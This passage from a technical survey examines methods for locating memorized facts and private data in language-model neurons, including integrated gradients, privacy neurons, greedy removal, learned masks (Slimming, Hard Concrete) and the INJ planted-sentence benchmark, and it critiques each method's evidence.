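Later work has questioned whether these neurons store facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the scoring with 20 prompts on one layer of a different language model. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons for each prompt belonged to a group of 27 that direct the flow of information through the model, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability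 of the correct answer by 8 percentage points. According to *Darkness Visible*, these neurons push the model towards common function words, and attention supplies the facts.

This is strong evidence against taking a high gradient score as proof of storage. Its implications for the original result are less clear, and *Darkness Visible* does not settle whether BERT's knowledge neurons are of the same kind. The filter across wordings would not have removed neurons that score highly on every prompt. But in BERT, facts of different kinds shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons on average, which would be unlikely if one small group dominated every list.

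There is also recent evidence for more specific neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) used prompts about different attributes of the same person or thing to look for neurons tied to that entity rather than to a single fact. It reports small sets of neurons in early layers that act as access points to one entity, though not for every entity, and they may not be the only route.

### Privacy neurons

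Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, trained BERT further on emails from the energy company Enron. They then used integrated gradients to look for what they call privacy neurons, the ones responsible for phone numbers, names and other private text.

Dai and colleagues had scored one-word answers, but a phone number takes several tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore start from the probability of the whole sequence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The formula they arrive at adds up each token's gradient divided by that token's probability:

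$$A_i=\frac{\beta_i}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{P_t}\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial h_i}.$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the neuron's actual activation, $m$ is the number of steps (again 20), and $P_t$ is the probability of token $t$ with the neuron at the fraction $j/m$ of its activation. Strictly, this is the gradient of the logarithm of the sequence's probability, so it differs from the original product. In practice, using the logarithm keeps one very unlikely token from shrinking the whole score towards zero.

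They measured leakage of phone numbers with a quantity called exposure. To compute it, one ranks all possible numbers by how likely the model finds them:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of candidates})-\log_2(\text{rank of the true number}).$$

Each additional point of exposure means the true number ranks twice as high among all candidates. For 20 memorized phone numbers, zeroing 200 privacy neurons lowered the average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, while perplexity on other emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. An exposure of 9.78 still puts a number in about the top 1/900 of candidates. A BERT that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.58.

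In a separate test, Dai and colleagues' method lowered exposure from 15.54 to 10.75, but zeroing 200 randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 12.48, which is more than half of the same reduction. The method's scores do help, but much less than the headline reduction suggests. Random removal also left perplexity unchanged, which shows that general damage to a model can weaken its recall of a memorized number without affecting its predictions on ordinary text.

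The experiment also didn't locate individual phone numbers. Wu and colleagues took the highest-scoring neurons for each private sequence, counted how many sequences each neuron appeared in, and zeroed those with the highest counts. This favours neurons shared by many phone numbers. It may be the right choice for a company that wants to remove all of them, but it can't show where one number is stored. With 1,000 items to remove, even zeroing 2,000 neurons lowered exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity rose to 3.81.

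The scores also depended on the prompt. With "Contact me at", the phrase that had introduced the numbers in training, exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77. With "My phone number is", it fell only from 13.41 to 12.96. Wu and colleagues count this as robustness because exposure fell for every prompt they tried, but the difference between prompts suggests that they mostly found neurons that link one phrase to the numbers, and left intact other ways the model can produce them.

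### A greedy search for the neurons behind one label

The scores so far come from a single ranking of the intact network. In 2023, Maini and colleagues instead removed one neuron from an image classifier, computed the scores again on the damaged network, and continued until the classifier changed its answer. A search like this is called greedy because it takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back. For one training image, it works as follows:

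1. Make five copies of the image with different random noise added to the pixels, and average the network's outputs for them.
2. Compute the loss on the image's training label from that average, and subtract the average loss on a random batch of training images.
3. Find the neuron with the largest gradient for this difference, searching all layers.
4. Set that neuron to zero.
5. Repeat from the first step until the network no longer predicts the training label.

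In their notation, with $\overline{F}$ for the network averaged over the noisy copies, each round picks neuron $j$ of layer $l$ by

$$\arg\max_{l,j}\left[\nabla_{\theta_l}\!\left(\ell(\overline{F}(x_i),y_i)-\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{L}(S,\overline{F})\right)\right]_j .$$

The first term favours neurons whose removal should hurt performance on the target. The second penalizes neurons whose removal would also hurt performance on other images, which none of the text methods above take into account. In the linear layers, Maini and colleagues zero single weights and call each one a neuron, so their neuron counts mix whole channels with single weights.

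The search takes little compute, since one round of gradients ranks every neuron and most searches need only a few rounds. The drawback is that a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, whereas setting a channel to zero is a large one. A first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing would also include the neuron's current value, which the printed formula omits.

The first step adds noise because of adversarial examples. Image classifiers are known to change their answer after tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image that a person would not notice. A search that follows gradients can exploit the same weakness inside the network and find a neuron whose removal happens to flip the answer for this exact arrangement of pixels. The same removal might not flip the answer for a copy with slightly different pixels, in which case the neuron would be little evidence of how the network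 remembers the image. Averaging over five noisy copies means that a removal has to work for slightly altered versions of the image. It does not protect against larger changes, such as a crop or a different background.

Maini and colleagues ran the search on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, using 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean images. They averaged the number of removals for each image over 30 random training runs. Flipping the prediction for a mislabelled image took 5.1 removals on average, compared with 15.7 for a clean one, and over 90% of the mislabelled images took fewer than 10. After the removals, accuracy on the remaining training images was about 10 percentage points higher when the target image was mislabelled than when it was clean. The removed neurons were spread across many layers, with a similar distribution for both groups.

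The number of removals can also be used to detect wrong labels, since mislabelled images should need fewer removals than clean ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a method ranks a random mislabelled image as more likely to be mislabelled than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The removal count reached an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.87 for a method based on how early the network learns each image and 0.93 for one based on how soon it forgets each image during further training.

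### Few neurons, or a fragile prediction?

Maini and colleagues conclude that a few neurons are responsible for a memorized label, but the same counts could appear in a network with no neurons devoted to particular images.

Suppose that each removal lowers the margin of the training label by 1. A mislabelled image with a margin of 5 flips after about five removals, and a clean image with a margin of 15 flips after about fifteen. The counts differ only because the network was more confident about the clean image to begin with. Mislabelled images are likely to be closer to flipping. A cat labelled as a truck is an exception to what the network has learned about cats, so damage to any part of that exception may be enough to change the prediction to "cat". To flip a clean photograph of a cat, the search has to damage the network until it predicts a wrong class, despite features that thousands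 of other cat pictures support.

The better accuracy after removal also fits both explanations, because removing five neurons would normally do less damage than removing sixteen, whichever neurons they are. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of neurons for both groups. Maini and colleagues report neither that comparison nor a control with randomly chosen neurons, and Wu and colleagues' result with random neurons shows how much such a control can matter. The AUC fits both explanations too, since a fragile prediction is a good sign of a wrong label even if the network stores nothing in a particular place. The forgetting method, which scored higher, doesn't look at individual neurons.

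Matching the images by margin would separate the two explanations better. If mislabelled images still needed far fewer removals than clean images with the same margin, the case for a small set of responsible neurons would be much stronger. Running the search on rare but correctly labelled images would also help, because the network has no opposing label to revert to. Maini and colleagues tested such images layer by layer but report no neuron counts for them.

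The search shows that removing a handful of neurons is often enough to flip a memorized label and does limited damage elsewhere. It doesn't show that these neurons store the label in a way that the neurons behind a clean label do not.

### When two neurons back each other up

The rankings also have a different problem. Suppose a model has memorized a text, and at one token the correct answer has a margin of 12 over its only competitor. Two neurons each add 6 to that margin. With two candidates, the loss at margin $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$.

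| Neurons removed | Margin | Probability of the correct token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 |
| Either one | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Zero-out gives each neuron a score of about 0.0025. Adding the two scores would predict that zeroing both neurons raises the loss by 0.005, but the true rise is about 140 times as large. Either neuron can keep the prediction almost certain without the other, so neither looks important.

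Low scores are a problem because they can put the neurons in the wrong order. Suppose that at another token in the same text, the model has a margin of only 1, and a third neuron contributes half of it. Removing that neuron raises the loss at that token from 0.31 to 0.47, an increase about 65 times the score of either neuron in the pair, though the model still prefers the correct token. Zero-out therefore ranks the third neuron first. An experimenter who can remove only two neurons might then remove it and one of the pair, and the model would still recite the text without an error.

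The Activations method doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use the loss. If both neurons make large contributions, it ranks both highly, along with every other neuron that makes a large contribution for unrelated reasons. With integrated gradients, the scores depend on whether the two neurons are in the same layer. If they are, and the method scales the whole layer together, as Chang and colleagues do, the margin moves from 0 to 12 along the path and each neuron gets half of the fall in probability, or about 0.25. If they are in different layers, each path changes only one of them, so the margin moves from 6 to 12 and each neuron scores about 0.0025. The second case is probably common, since memorized text seems to depend on neurons in many layers.

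The greedy search handles redundancy better once it has removed one of the two neurons. With both in place, the margin is 12 and the gradient for each is tiny, so the first choice is still difficult. Removing one lowers the margin to 6 and makes the gradient for the other about 400 times as large, so the next round is likely to pick it.

Real models show similar behaviour. In 2023, Chen and colleagues looked for what they call degenerate knowledge neurons in two multilingual models. They took the neurons that integrated gradients had found for a fact, such as the capital of Tanzania, and kept those that barely lowered the probability of the correct answer when removed individually. They then removed these neurons in pairs and found that removing some pairs caused a large drop. Chen and colleagues also stress that these neurons are not spare copies that can be safely deleted, since each may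 also contribute to other facts.

They limited the search to pairs because testing every subset would take too much computation. Ten neurons have 45 pairs but 1,023 possible subsets, and each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the idea to larger groups of neurons that can each express the same fact independently. Both methods start from a shortlist of neurons, so they never test a pair whose members each scored too low to make the shortlist. Without a shortlist, they would have to test about 47 billion pairs in GPT2-XL.

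In an example from Hakimi and colleagues, a model continues the memorized opening of *Pride and Prejudice* from "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a", and gives the same continuation after they zero a neuron that their method located. They then change the neuron's output vector so that it counts against the target token. In the two-neuron example, this would be like changing one neuron's contribution from +6 to −7. The margin falls to −1 and the model picks the other token, although the second neuron still supports the original text as strongly as before. Hakimi and colleagues therefore claim only to suppress the continuation, not to remove the underlying information.

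Chang and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when they removed many neurons at once. Zero-out directly measures the effect of removing each neuron, but it was not the best method for erasing the target text or for preserving other texts. They conclude that the effects of removing single neurons do not reliably predict the effect of removing many together. Methods that learn a mask over all the neurons jointly can account for these combined effects without testing each combination.

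## Learning a mask over all neurons together

A mask is a set of multipliers between 0 and 1, one for each neuron. Learned masks come from network pruning, in which engineers remove the parts of a network that it can do without, usually to make it smaller and faster. Chang and colleagues adapted two pruning methods to memorized text. They freeze the model's weights, multiply each feed-forward neuron's activation by its own mask value, and train only the mask. A layer's output becomes

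$$o=\sum_i m_i h_i v_i ,$$

so neuron $i$ works normally when $m_i=1$ and contributes nothing when $m_i=0$. In GPT2-XL, this means training about 307,000 numbers instead of 1.5 billion.

Training trades off how well the model recites the target against how many neurons it needs. The experimenter then switches off the neurons with the highest final mask values. All the mask values change together during training, so each neuron's final value depends on which others are still on. The values therefore can't be reused to search only part of the network. Chang and colleagues would have had to train a new mask to search a single layer, so they left both mask methods out of their single-layer comparison.

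### Slimming

The first method, Slimming, takes its name from a 2017 technique for shrinking convolutional networks. It minimizes

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\sum_i |m_i| ,\qquad 0\le m_i\le 1 .$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the memorization loss from the previous section, computed with the mask in place, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the L1 penalty (the sum of absolute values). Every multiplier starts at 1, so training begins with the intact model. Chang and colleagues clip the multipliers to the range from 0 to 1. The final value of $m_i$ is the neuron's attribution score.

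With an L1 penalty, lowering a multiplier from 1 to 0.9 saves exactly as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0. Training therefore turns each neuron down as far as recall allows, and many neurons end up partly on. Take a memorized ending of two tokens, with two candidates for each. One neuron supplies the whole margin of 12 at the first token, and another supplies the whole margin of 4 at the second. If their mask values are $a$ and $b$ and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the objective is

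$$\tfrac12\left[\ln(1+e^{-12a})+\ln(1+e^{-4b})\right]+0.05\,(a+b).$$

It is smallest at $a\approx0.40$ and $b\approx0.92$. Setting either neuron to zero would lower the probability of its token to 0.5, so the two are equally important for recall. Yet the neuron with the larger contribution gets less than half the other's score, because it can be turned down further before the prediction gets worse.

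The deletion test replaces these partial values, setting the highest-scoring neurons to 0 and returning all the others to 1. The resulting network is very different from the one that produced the scores. Recall may also depend on many neurons with low values. If all neurons contribute equally when fully on, a thousand neurons at 0.05 together contribute as much as fifty at 1, but none of the thousand would rank near the top.

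### Hard Concrete

An L0 penalty, which counts the neurons left on, would avoid this problem because it is the same for a neuron kept at 0.4 as for one kept at 1. But a count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and $n$ neurons have $2^n$ possible on-off combinations, which is too many to try one by one. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got around this by making each multiplier random and learning its probability distribution, which they named the hard concrete distribution. They trained the network's weights at the same time to obtain smaller networks, whereas Chang and colleagues keep the weights frozen.

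Each neuron has one learned number, $\alpha$, which controls how likely it is to be on. At every training step, the method produces a mask value for the neuron as follows:

1. Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
2. Convert it into $s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{u}{1-u}+\ln\alpha\right]\right)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. This is the binary concrete variable. It lies between 0 and 1 but never reaches either.
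3. Stretch its range to run from $\gamma=-0.1$ to $\zeta=1.1$, which gives $\bar s=1.2s-0.1$.
4. Clip the result, so that anything below 0 becomes exactly 0 and anything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

The temperature $\beta$ is fixed in advance. For a neuron with $\ln\alpha=1$ and the temperature of 2/3 that Louizos and colleagues used, four draws give these values:

| $u$ | $s$ | Stretched | Mask value |
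|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1 |

Over many draws, this neuron's mask value is exactly 0 about 7% of the time, exactly 1 about 35% of the time, and in between the other 58%. Lowering the temperature to 0.025 reduces the in-between share to about 2%. This makes the mask nearly binary, but it also makes training harder because draws clipped to 0 or 1 pass no gradient back from the memorization loss. Only the in-between draws show how changing $\alpha$ would affect recall.

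Although the number of neurons that are on is random, its average is a smooth function of the learned numbers. The penalty is this average:

$$R=\sum_i \Pr(\text{mask value}_i\neq 0)=\sum_i\sigma\!\left(\ln\alpha_i-\beta\ln\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

The neuron in the example adds 0.93 to the sum. Once a neuron is almost always on, raising $\ln\alpha$ further barely increases the sum; going from 3 to 5 would add less than 0.01. Unlike the L1 penalty, this penalty doesn't keep lowering the mask value of a neuron that recall needs.

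Chang and colleagues minimize $\ell(x)+\lambda R$ and score each neuron by $\sigma(\ln\alpha_i)$, which is 0.73 in the example. Louizos and colleagues also stretch and clip this number to get a final mask value, here 0.78. Skipping those steps lets Chang and colleagues rank neurons that would otherwise tie at exactly 0 or 1. A final mask value can still fall between 0 and 1, as 0.78 does, so Hard Concrete reduces the mismatch with all-or-nothing removal but may not eliminate it.

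### Sufficient neurons and necessary ones

In both methods, training finds neurons that are sufficient for recall, meaning that the model can recite the target with those neurons on and most of the others off. But the experimenter then switches those neurons off and leaves everything else on, which stops recall only if the neurons are also necessary.

A neuron can have one of the two properties without the other when neurons are redundant. In the earlier example, two neurons each added 6 to a margin of 12. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each neuron left on. The loss plus penalty is then 0.2 with both neurons on, 0.1025 with one, and 0.69 with neither, so the mask with the lowest total keeps one neuron and drops the other. Removing only the high-scoring neuron from the original model leaves the other fully active, and the model still gives the correct token a probability of 0.9975.

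Slimming avoids this particular mistake because its penalty depends only on the sum of the two values. If both start at 1, they fall together and end with the same score. A penalty that strictly counts the neurons kept would instead favor removing the backup.

A mask can also miss a necessary neuron. Suppose neuron A adds 4 to the margin, neuron B adds 3, and neuron C subtracts 5. The intact model gets the token right with a margin of 2, and removing either A or B makes the prediction wrong. But a mask can switch off C, and then B is no longer needed. With a penalty of 0.1 for each neuron kept, the mask with the lowest total loss keeps only A and gives B a low score.

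Sufficiency and necessity do agree when recall needs two neurons together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap activations between runs of a model, calls this an AND circuit and contrasts it with an OR circuit, where either component is enough. In an AND circuit, the mask has to keep both neurons, and removing either one stops recall. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains that a greedy search that restores one component at a time can miss part of an AND circuit, because restoring either component alone changes nothing. Joint training has an advantage here because the mask starts with both components on.

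Some evidence suggests that the difference matters for real memorized text. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M, a small open language model, had memorized perfectly. They used gradient-based scores instead of a learned mask to find circuits, which are small sets of connections between the model's components, and tested whether each circuit could block or trigger recall. Circuits that blocked recall also worked on code, emails and web text, while circuits that triggered it were more specific to one kind of text. Recall therefore seems to depend partly on general-purpose components, and finding these would count as a success in a test that only switches components off.

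### What the objective leaves out

Neither Slimming nor Hard Concrete has a loss term for any text other than the target. To recite an address, a model has to keep track of word order, spelling and the usual format of addresses, as well as the particular street and number. When most of the network is off, the neurons that handle these general tasks have to stay on, so they get high scores too. The penalty limits how many neurons the mask keeps but doesn't favour those needed only for the target.

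This probably helps explain why the learned masks erased more of the target than the other methods in Chang and colleagues' deletion tests, but also did more damage to control items. An obvious remedy is to reverse the objective and search directly for neurons whose removal stops recall of the target but leaves other text intact.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, did this for private data, using Hard Concrete masks on two GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Their data were the Enron emails and records of the European Court of Human Rights, which contain names, dates and other personal details. Training alternates between two losses:

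$$\mathcal{L}_m=\sum_{i}\log P(\text{private token }i),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{adv}=-\sum_{t}\log P(x_t).$$

Minimizing the first makes the private tokens less likely, while minimizing the second keeps the model good at predicting the text as a whole. A third term, with weight $\eta$, penalizes switching neurons off, so the neurons whose mask values end up at 0 are the located ones.

This objective tests necessity directly, because the rest of the model stays on. But the first loss keeps rewarding lower probabilities even after the model has stopped giving the private answer. As printed, the second loss also includes the private tokens, so the second step counteracts the first on the text that the method is supposed to erase.

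On the court records, switching off about 3.5% of neurons cut accuracy on private tokens to nearly zero, but accuracy on other text began to fall once more than 2% were off. With the compromise Chen and colleagues chose, the larger model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 20.0% on private tokens and from 80.0% to 74.7% on other text. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 31.9% to 18.1% on private tokens and from 59.1% to 50.2% on other text. They describe general ability as preserved, which is a generous description of the smaller model's loss of about nine percentage points on other text. They compare the method with three other privacy techniques but don't report the effect of switching off an equal number of random neurons.

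The masks also identify categories of private data instead of individual items. Masks trained on two separate sets of dates selected largely the same neurons, while masks for different categories overlapped less. Chen and colleagues call this specificity, but it is of little help to someone who wants one address removed, since the same neurons are probably used for many other addresses.

More recent work has mostly continued with sets of texts. *CLUE* (2025) sorts neurons into those that matter for the data to be forgotten, those that matter for the data to be kept, and "conflict" neurons that matter for both, so it can edit each group differently. Slimming and Hard Concrete don't make this distinction, but CLUE's tests concern broad subjects such as dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. *SIMU* (2025) also uses a neuron mask, but creates it by applying a cut-off to attribution scores,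 so it still ranks neurons individually.

Sakarvadia and colleagues' methods, Subnet and BalancedSubnet, learn masks over individual weights rather than neurons. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) prunes attention heads, which Chang and colleagues' masks do not cover, and cuts the reproduction of memorized sequences by 44% to 94% across three models. Different pruning criteria removed different heads but still had this effect, which suggests that many different removals can disrupt recall.

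### Settings and running costs

If the penalty strength $\lambda$ is too weak, most neurons stay on and their scores barely differ. If it is too strong, the mask switches off neurons needed for recall, so the model stops reciting the target and the scores no longer reflect how the model recalled it. Experimenters should check that the masked model still produces the target before using the mask.

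Chang and colleagues also used each model's five tuning texts to choose the learning rate and number of training passes for both methods, and the temperature and starting value of $\alpha$ for Hard Concrete. They found both methods sensitive to these settings. They don't report the values in the paper, but their published code includes a script for each method. Chen and colleagues report a temperature of 0.025, a starting $\alpha$ of 2 and a penalty weight $\eta$ of 5. The penalty weights in the two studies aren't comparable, because one penalizes neurons that are on and the other neurons that are off.

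Five texts are few for tuning a sensitive method. If they were poems and software licences, the best settings for them might not suit a private address. It would make sense to tune for an address on other memorized addresses.

The experimenter must also decide how to turn the scores into a list of neurons. Chang and colleagues take an equal share of neurons from each layer, either 0.1% or 0.5%, which is about 16 or 82 neurons per layer in Pythia-6.9B. They also tried ranking the neurons from all layers together, using texts they had planted in randomly chosen weights, and generally found fewer of the right neurons. All their methods gave larger scores to neurons in the bottom layers, so a single ranking selected almost none from the upper layers.

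Training a mask takes less time than running the more exhaustive methods. Chang and colleagues measured the times for one text below on Pythia-6.9B with a single RTX A6000 graphics card, and the last column multiplies them by 500, the number of test texts.

| Method | One text | 500 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.3 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Slimming | 12 seconds | 1.7 hours |
| Hard Concrete | 1 minute | 8.3 hours |
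| Integrated gradients | 43 minutes | 15 days |
| Zero-out | 8.5 hours | 177 days |

These times cover one run per text with the settings already chosen. Trying 50 combinations of settings on the five tuning texts would take another 50 minutes for Slimming and about four hours for Hard Concrete.

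## Testing the methods on planted text

Every method in the last two sections produces a list of neurons. If the model memorized the text in ordinary training, nobody can check that list, because nobody knows which neurons hold the text. Comparing the methods with one another doesn't solve the problem. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) argue in *LACUNA* that treating one method's list as the correct answer is circular. It measures only whether the other methods agree with it, and they may all be wrong.

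In 2023 Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the neurons first. In their INJ benchmark (short for "injection"), they trained a small, random set of neurons in a language model to memorize a new sentence and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then ran each localization method and counted how many of the trained neurons it found.

### Planting a sentence

The sentence has to be new to the model, since otherwise other weights might already hold it. Chang and colleagues use 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. They test four models whose training data predate that year: GPT2 with 124 million parameters, GPT2-XL, and the two Pythia models. For each sentence, the procedure is as follows:

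1. Start from the original model and pool the output vectors $v_i$ of all its feed-forward layers.
2. Pick 1% or 0.1% of these vectors at random, with a new choice for every sentence.
3. Train only those vectors on the sentence until the average loss per token falls below 0.05. At that loss, the model gives the correct tokens an average probability (the geometric mean) of about 95%.
4. Run each localization method on the resulting model, with the sentence's first token as the prompt and the rest as the ending.

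Each sentence gets its own copy of the model, so no copy contains more than one planted text. Each output vector belongs to one neuron, so finding the trained vectors identifies their neurons. GPT2 has 12 feed-forward layers with 3,072 neurons each, so 0.1% of its neurons is 37. In Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% is 524 neurons.

### Scoring by recall

Let $\Gamma$ be the set of neurons whose vectors the experimenters trained, and $\hat\Gamma$ the set that a method selects. The score is the share of the trained neurons that the method found:

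$$\text{Recall}=\frac{|\Gamma\cap\hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}.$$

Suppose a network has two layers of ten neurons each, and the experimenters trained neurons 3, 8 and 9 in the first layer and neuron 5 in the second. A method selects the two highest-scoring neurons in each layer, which are 3 and 8 in the first and 5 and 7 in the second. It has found three of the four trained neurons, so its recall is 75%. Selecting two neurons per layer at random would give an average recall of 20%.

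If the method selected four neurons per layer, including all the trained ones, its recall would be 100% even though half of its eight neurons would be wrong. Recall doesn't directly penalize wrong neurons, so only the limit on the list's length stops a method from selecting every neuron.

Chang and colleagues choose the trained neurons at random from all layers together, but each method has to select the same number from every layer. In the example, a method could select only two neurons per layer, so none could have found all three trained neurons in the first layer. In GPT2, a 0.1% list includes three neurons per layer, but the random choice puts more than three trained neurons in some layers and fewer in others. Even a perfect method would therefore find only about 77% of them on average. Longer lists mostly remove this limit.

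### How many planted neurons the methods found

The table shows the results when Chang and colleagues trained 0.1% of the vectors and each method selected 0.5% of the neurons, five times as many as were trained. Random selection would find about 0.5% of the trained neurons.

| Model | Neurons trained | Neurons selected | Recall, Hard Concrete | Recall, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
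| GPT2 | 37 | about 180 | 93.7% | 84.8% |
| GPT2-XL | 307 | about 1,540 | 68.0% | 29.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 328 | about 1,640 | 86.7% | 30.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 524 | about 2,620 | 82.3% | 39.6% |

All five methods do far better than chance. Even the lowest figure in the table is about 60 times the random baseline. But the methods also select many wrong neurons. In GPT2-XL, Hard Concrete finds about 209 of the 307 trained neurons, along with more than 1,300 that the experimenters did not train.

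Slimming and Hard Concrete, the two methods that learn a mask, do best overall. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the joint training of the mask values. Slimming is slightly ahead of Hard Concrete in both GPT2 models. Activations is usually the weakest method, but when only 0.1% of the vectors carry the text, it finds more of them than integrated gradients does in both Pythia models. It is also much faster than integrated gradients.

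Chang and colleagues used paired t-tests to check that the learned masks' lead over integrated gradients was not due to chance. Each test compared one of the masks with integrated gradients on the same sentences, and each mask was tested on 24 combinations of model, share of vectors trained and length of list. With 24 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about one false positive even if the methods were equally good, so they divided the threshold by 24 (the Bonferroni correction), to about 0.002. Slimming's lead was significant in all 24 tests and Hard Concrete's in 23. The exception was GPT2 with 0.1% trained and 0.1% selected, where the p-value was 0.006.

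The tests leave little doubt that learned masks are better than integrated gradients at finding planted neurons. They don't compare the two masks with each other or with Zero-out.

Chang and colleagues also repeated the 0.1% experiment on GPT2 with a new random choice of vectors, and again with 328 sentences from 2021 to 2023. Hard Concrete found 94.6% of the neurons both times, and integrated gradients found about 84%. These checks are reassuring, but they cover only the smallest model, where the methods differ least. Integrated gradients does nearly as well as Hard Concrete in GPT2 but less than half as well in the other three models, so a comparison on GPT2 alone would have been misleading.

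Chang and colleagues also chose the methods' settings using five sentences for which they knew the correct neurons. They could not do this for naturally memorized text, such as a private address, because the correct neurons are unknown.

### Why fewer trained vectors are easier to find

Every method had higher recall when 0.1% of the vectors (37 neurons) were trained than when 1% (369 neurons) were, even though the methods' lists were also ten times shorter. Random selection did worse with the smaller set. Chang and colleagues attribute the methods' higher recall to the information being more concentrated.

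Suppose the trained vectors in GPT2 must together add 12 to a token's margin, and all contribute equally. With 369 vectors, each adds about 0.03, which is easy to confuse with the small contributions of ordinary neurons. With 37 vectors, each adds about 0.32, so removing one has a larger effect and a mask is more likely to keep it.

The pattern is less regular when the methods rank neurons from all layers together instead of taking an equal share from each layer. As the share of trained neurons falls from 1% to 0.1%, Hard Concrete's recall rises from 32.8% to 63.6% in GPT2-XL but falls from 69.4% to 55.8% in Pythia-6.9B, again with lists five times as long as the set of trained neurons. Taking an equal share from each layer raises the 55.8% to 82.3%, so many of the trained neurons ranked high within their own layers but were left off the list because neurons in the bottom layers scored higher.

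### Trained neurons that may not carry the text

The benchmark counts every trained vector as part of the correct answer, but some of them may do nothing for the sentence. A layer's output is the sum of $h_i v_i$ over its neurons, so the gradient that trains vector $v_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i}=\sum_t h_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_t},$$

where $h_{i,t}$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ and $o_t$ is the layer's output there. If the neuron's activation is close to zero at every token of the sentence, the gradient is close to zero as well. Even if the optimizer moves the vector a long way, the neuron hardly affects the output, since its contribution is still the vector times a tiny activation. A method that rightly leaves this neuron out loses recall for doing so.

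Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that all the trained weights contribute. They respond by training fewer weights, which makes it less likely that the model can memorize the sentence without using them all, and they cite the higher recall at 0.1% as a sign that this works. It probably helps, but the model still has many more trainable weights than it needs. Each output vector in GPT2-XL has 1,600 components, so training 307 vectors gives the model almost half a million weights to adjust for a single sentence. Returning groups of trained vectors to their original values would show more directly which groups the sentence depends on.

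This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. If a fifth of the trained neurons were idle, a method that found every useful neuron and no others would score 80%. Comparisons between methods are less affected, because each method has to find the same neurons.

The neurons that the experimenters did not train pose a related problem. Only the trained weights hold the new information, and Chang and colleagues describe them as the only ones responsible for memorizing the new sentence. But the model still uses the rest of its weights to write English, and it could probably have predicted some of the words before it was trained on the sentence, such as "as" after "also known". Some untrained neurons may therefore be necessary for reciting the sentence. A method that selects them has found neurons that matter, but they take up places on the list without adding to its recall.

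### Planted text and natural text

Random placement spreads the sentence evenly over the layers, but there is little reason to think pretraining does the same. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* finds that the weights with the most influence on memorized text in the Pythia models are mostly in the lower attention and feed-forward layers, and that intervening on a small set of them stops recall. If that is right, the high scores that all the methods give to neurons in the bottom layers may be partly correct for natural text. These scores are mostly errors in the INJ benchmark, because the bottom layer contains no more planted vectors than any other.

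Planted text also differs in when the model learns it. Chang and colleagues add the sentence to a finished model and train on nothing else. In Pythia-1B, almost half of the memorized sequences in the *Don't Forget!* sample were already extractable halfway through pretraining, and the model learned many of their tokens while it was still learning basic grammar. For heavily duplicated texts, training on other data kept pushing the model away from the memorized answer, and repeated copies were needed to restore it. A planted sentence faces no such competing training. Boglioni and colleagues similarly criticize the INJ procedure for not balancing the new sentence with general language modelling. The trained vectors may therefore stand out more than those behind a naturally memorized address.

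Planted text may also differ from naturally memorized text in where the model stores it. The localization methods search only feed-forward neurons, a limitation that Chang and colleagues acknowledge. This does not affect their test, because they planted the sentence in those neurons, but natural text could be stored partly in attention heads. *Guess or Recall?* cites earlier work that linked memorized passages to a particular attention head in the lower layers.

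### One sentence per model

The benchmark also lacks control items. Chang and colleagues explain that they don't know which neurons hold the texts the model memorized in pretraining, so they have nothing to compare the planted sentence with. High recall therefore doesn't show that a method can tell one memorized text from another. A method that listed every vector that had changed since pretraining, without using the sentence at all, would score 100% with one planted sentence. If the experimenters planted two sentences in the same model, using separate neurons, half of that list would belong to the wrong sentence.

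The 2026 testbed LACUNA comes closer to this design. Boglioni and colleagues took 1,200 profiles of fictional people from an existing synthetic dataset, with details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and divided them into six groups. They then trained two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each group's details could change only 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random for that group, while ordinary text in the same training run could change any weight. The eligible weights included attention weights. Three groups serve as data to erase and the other three as controls.

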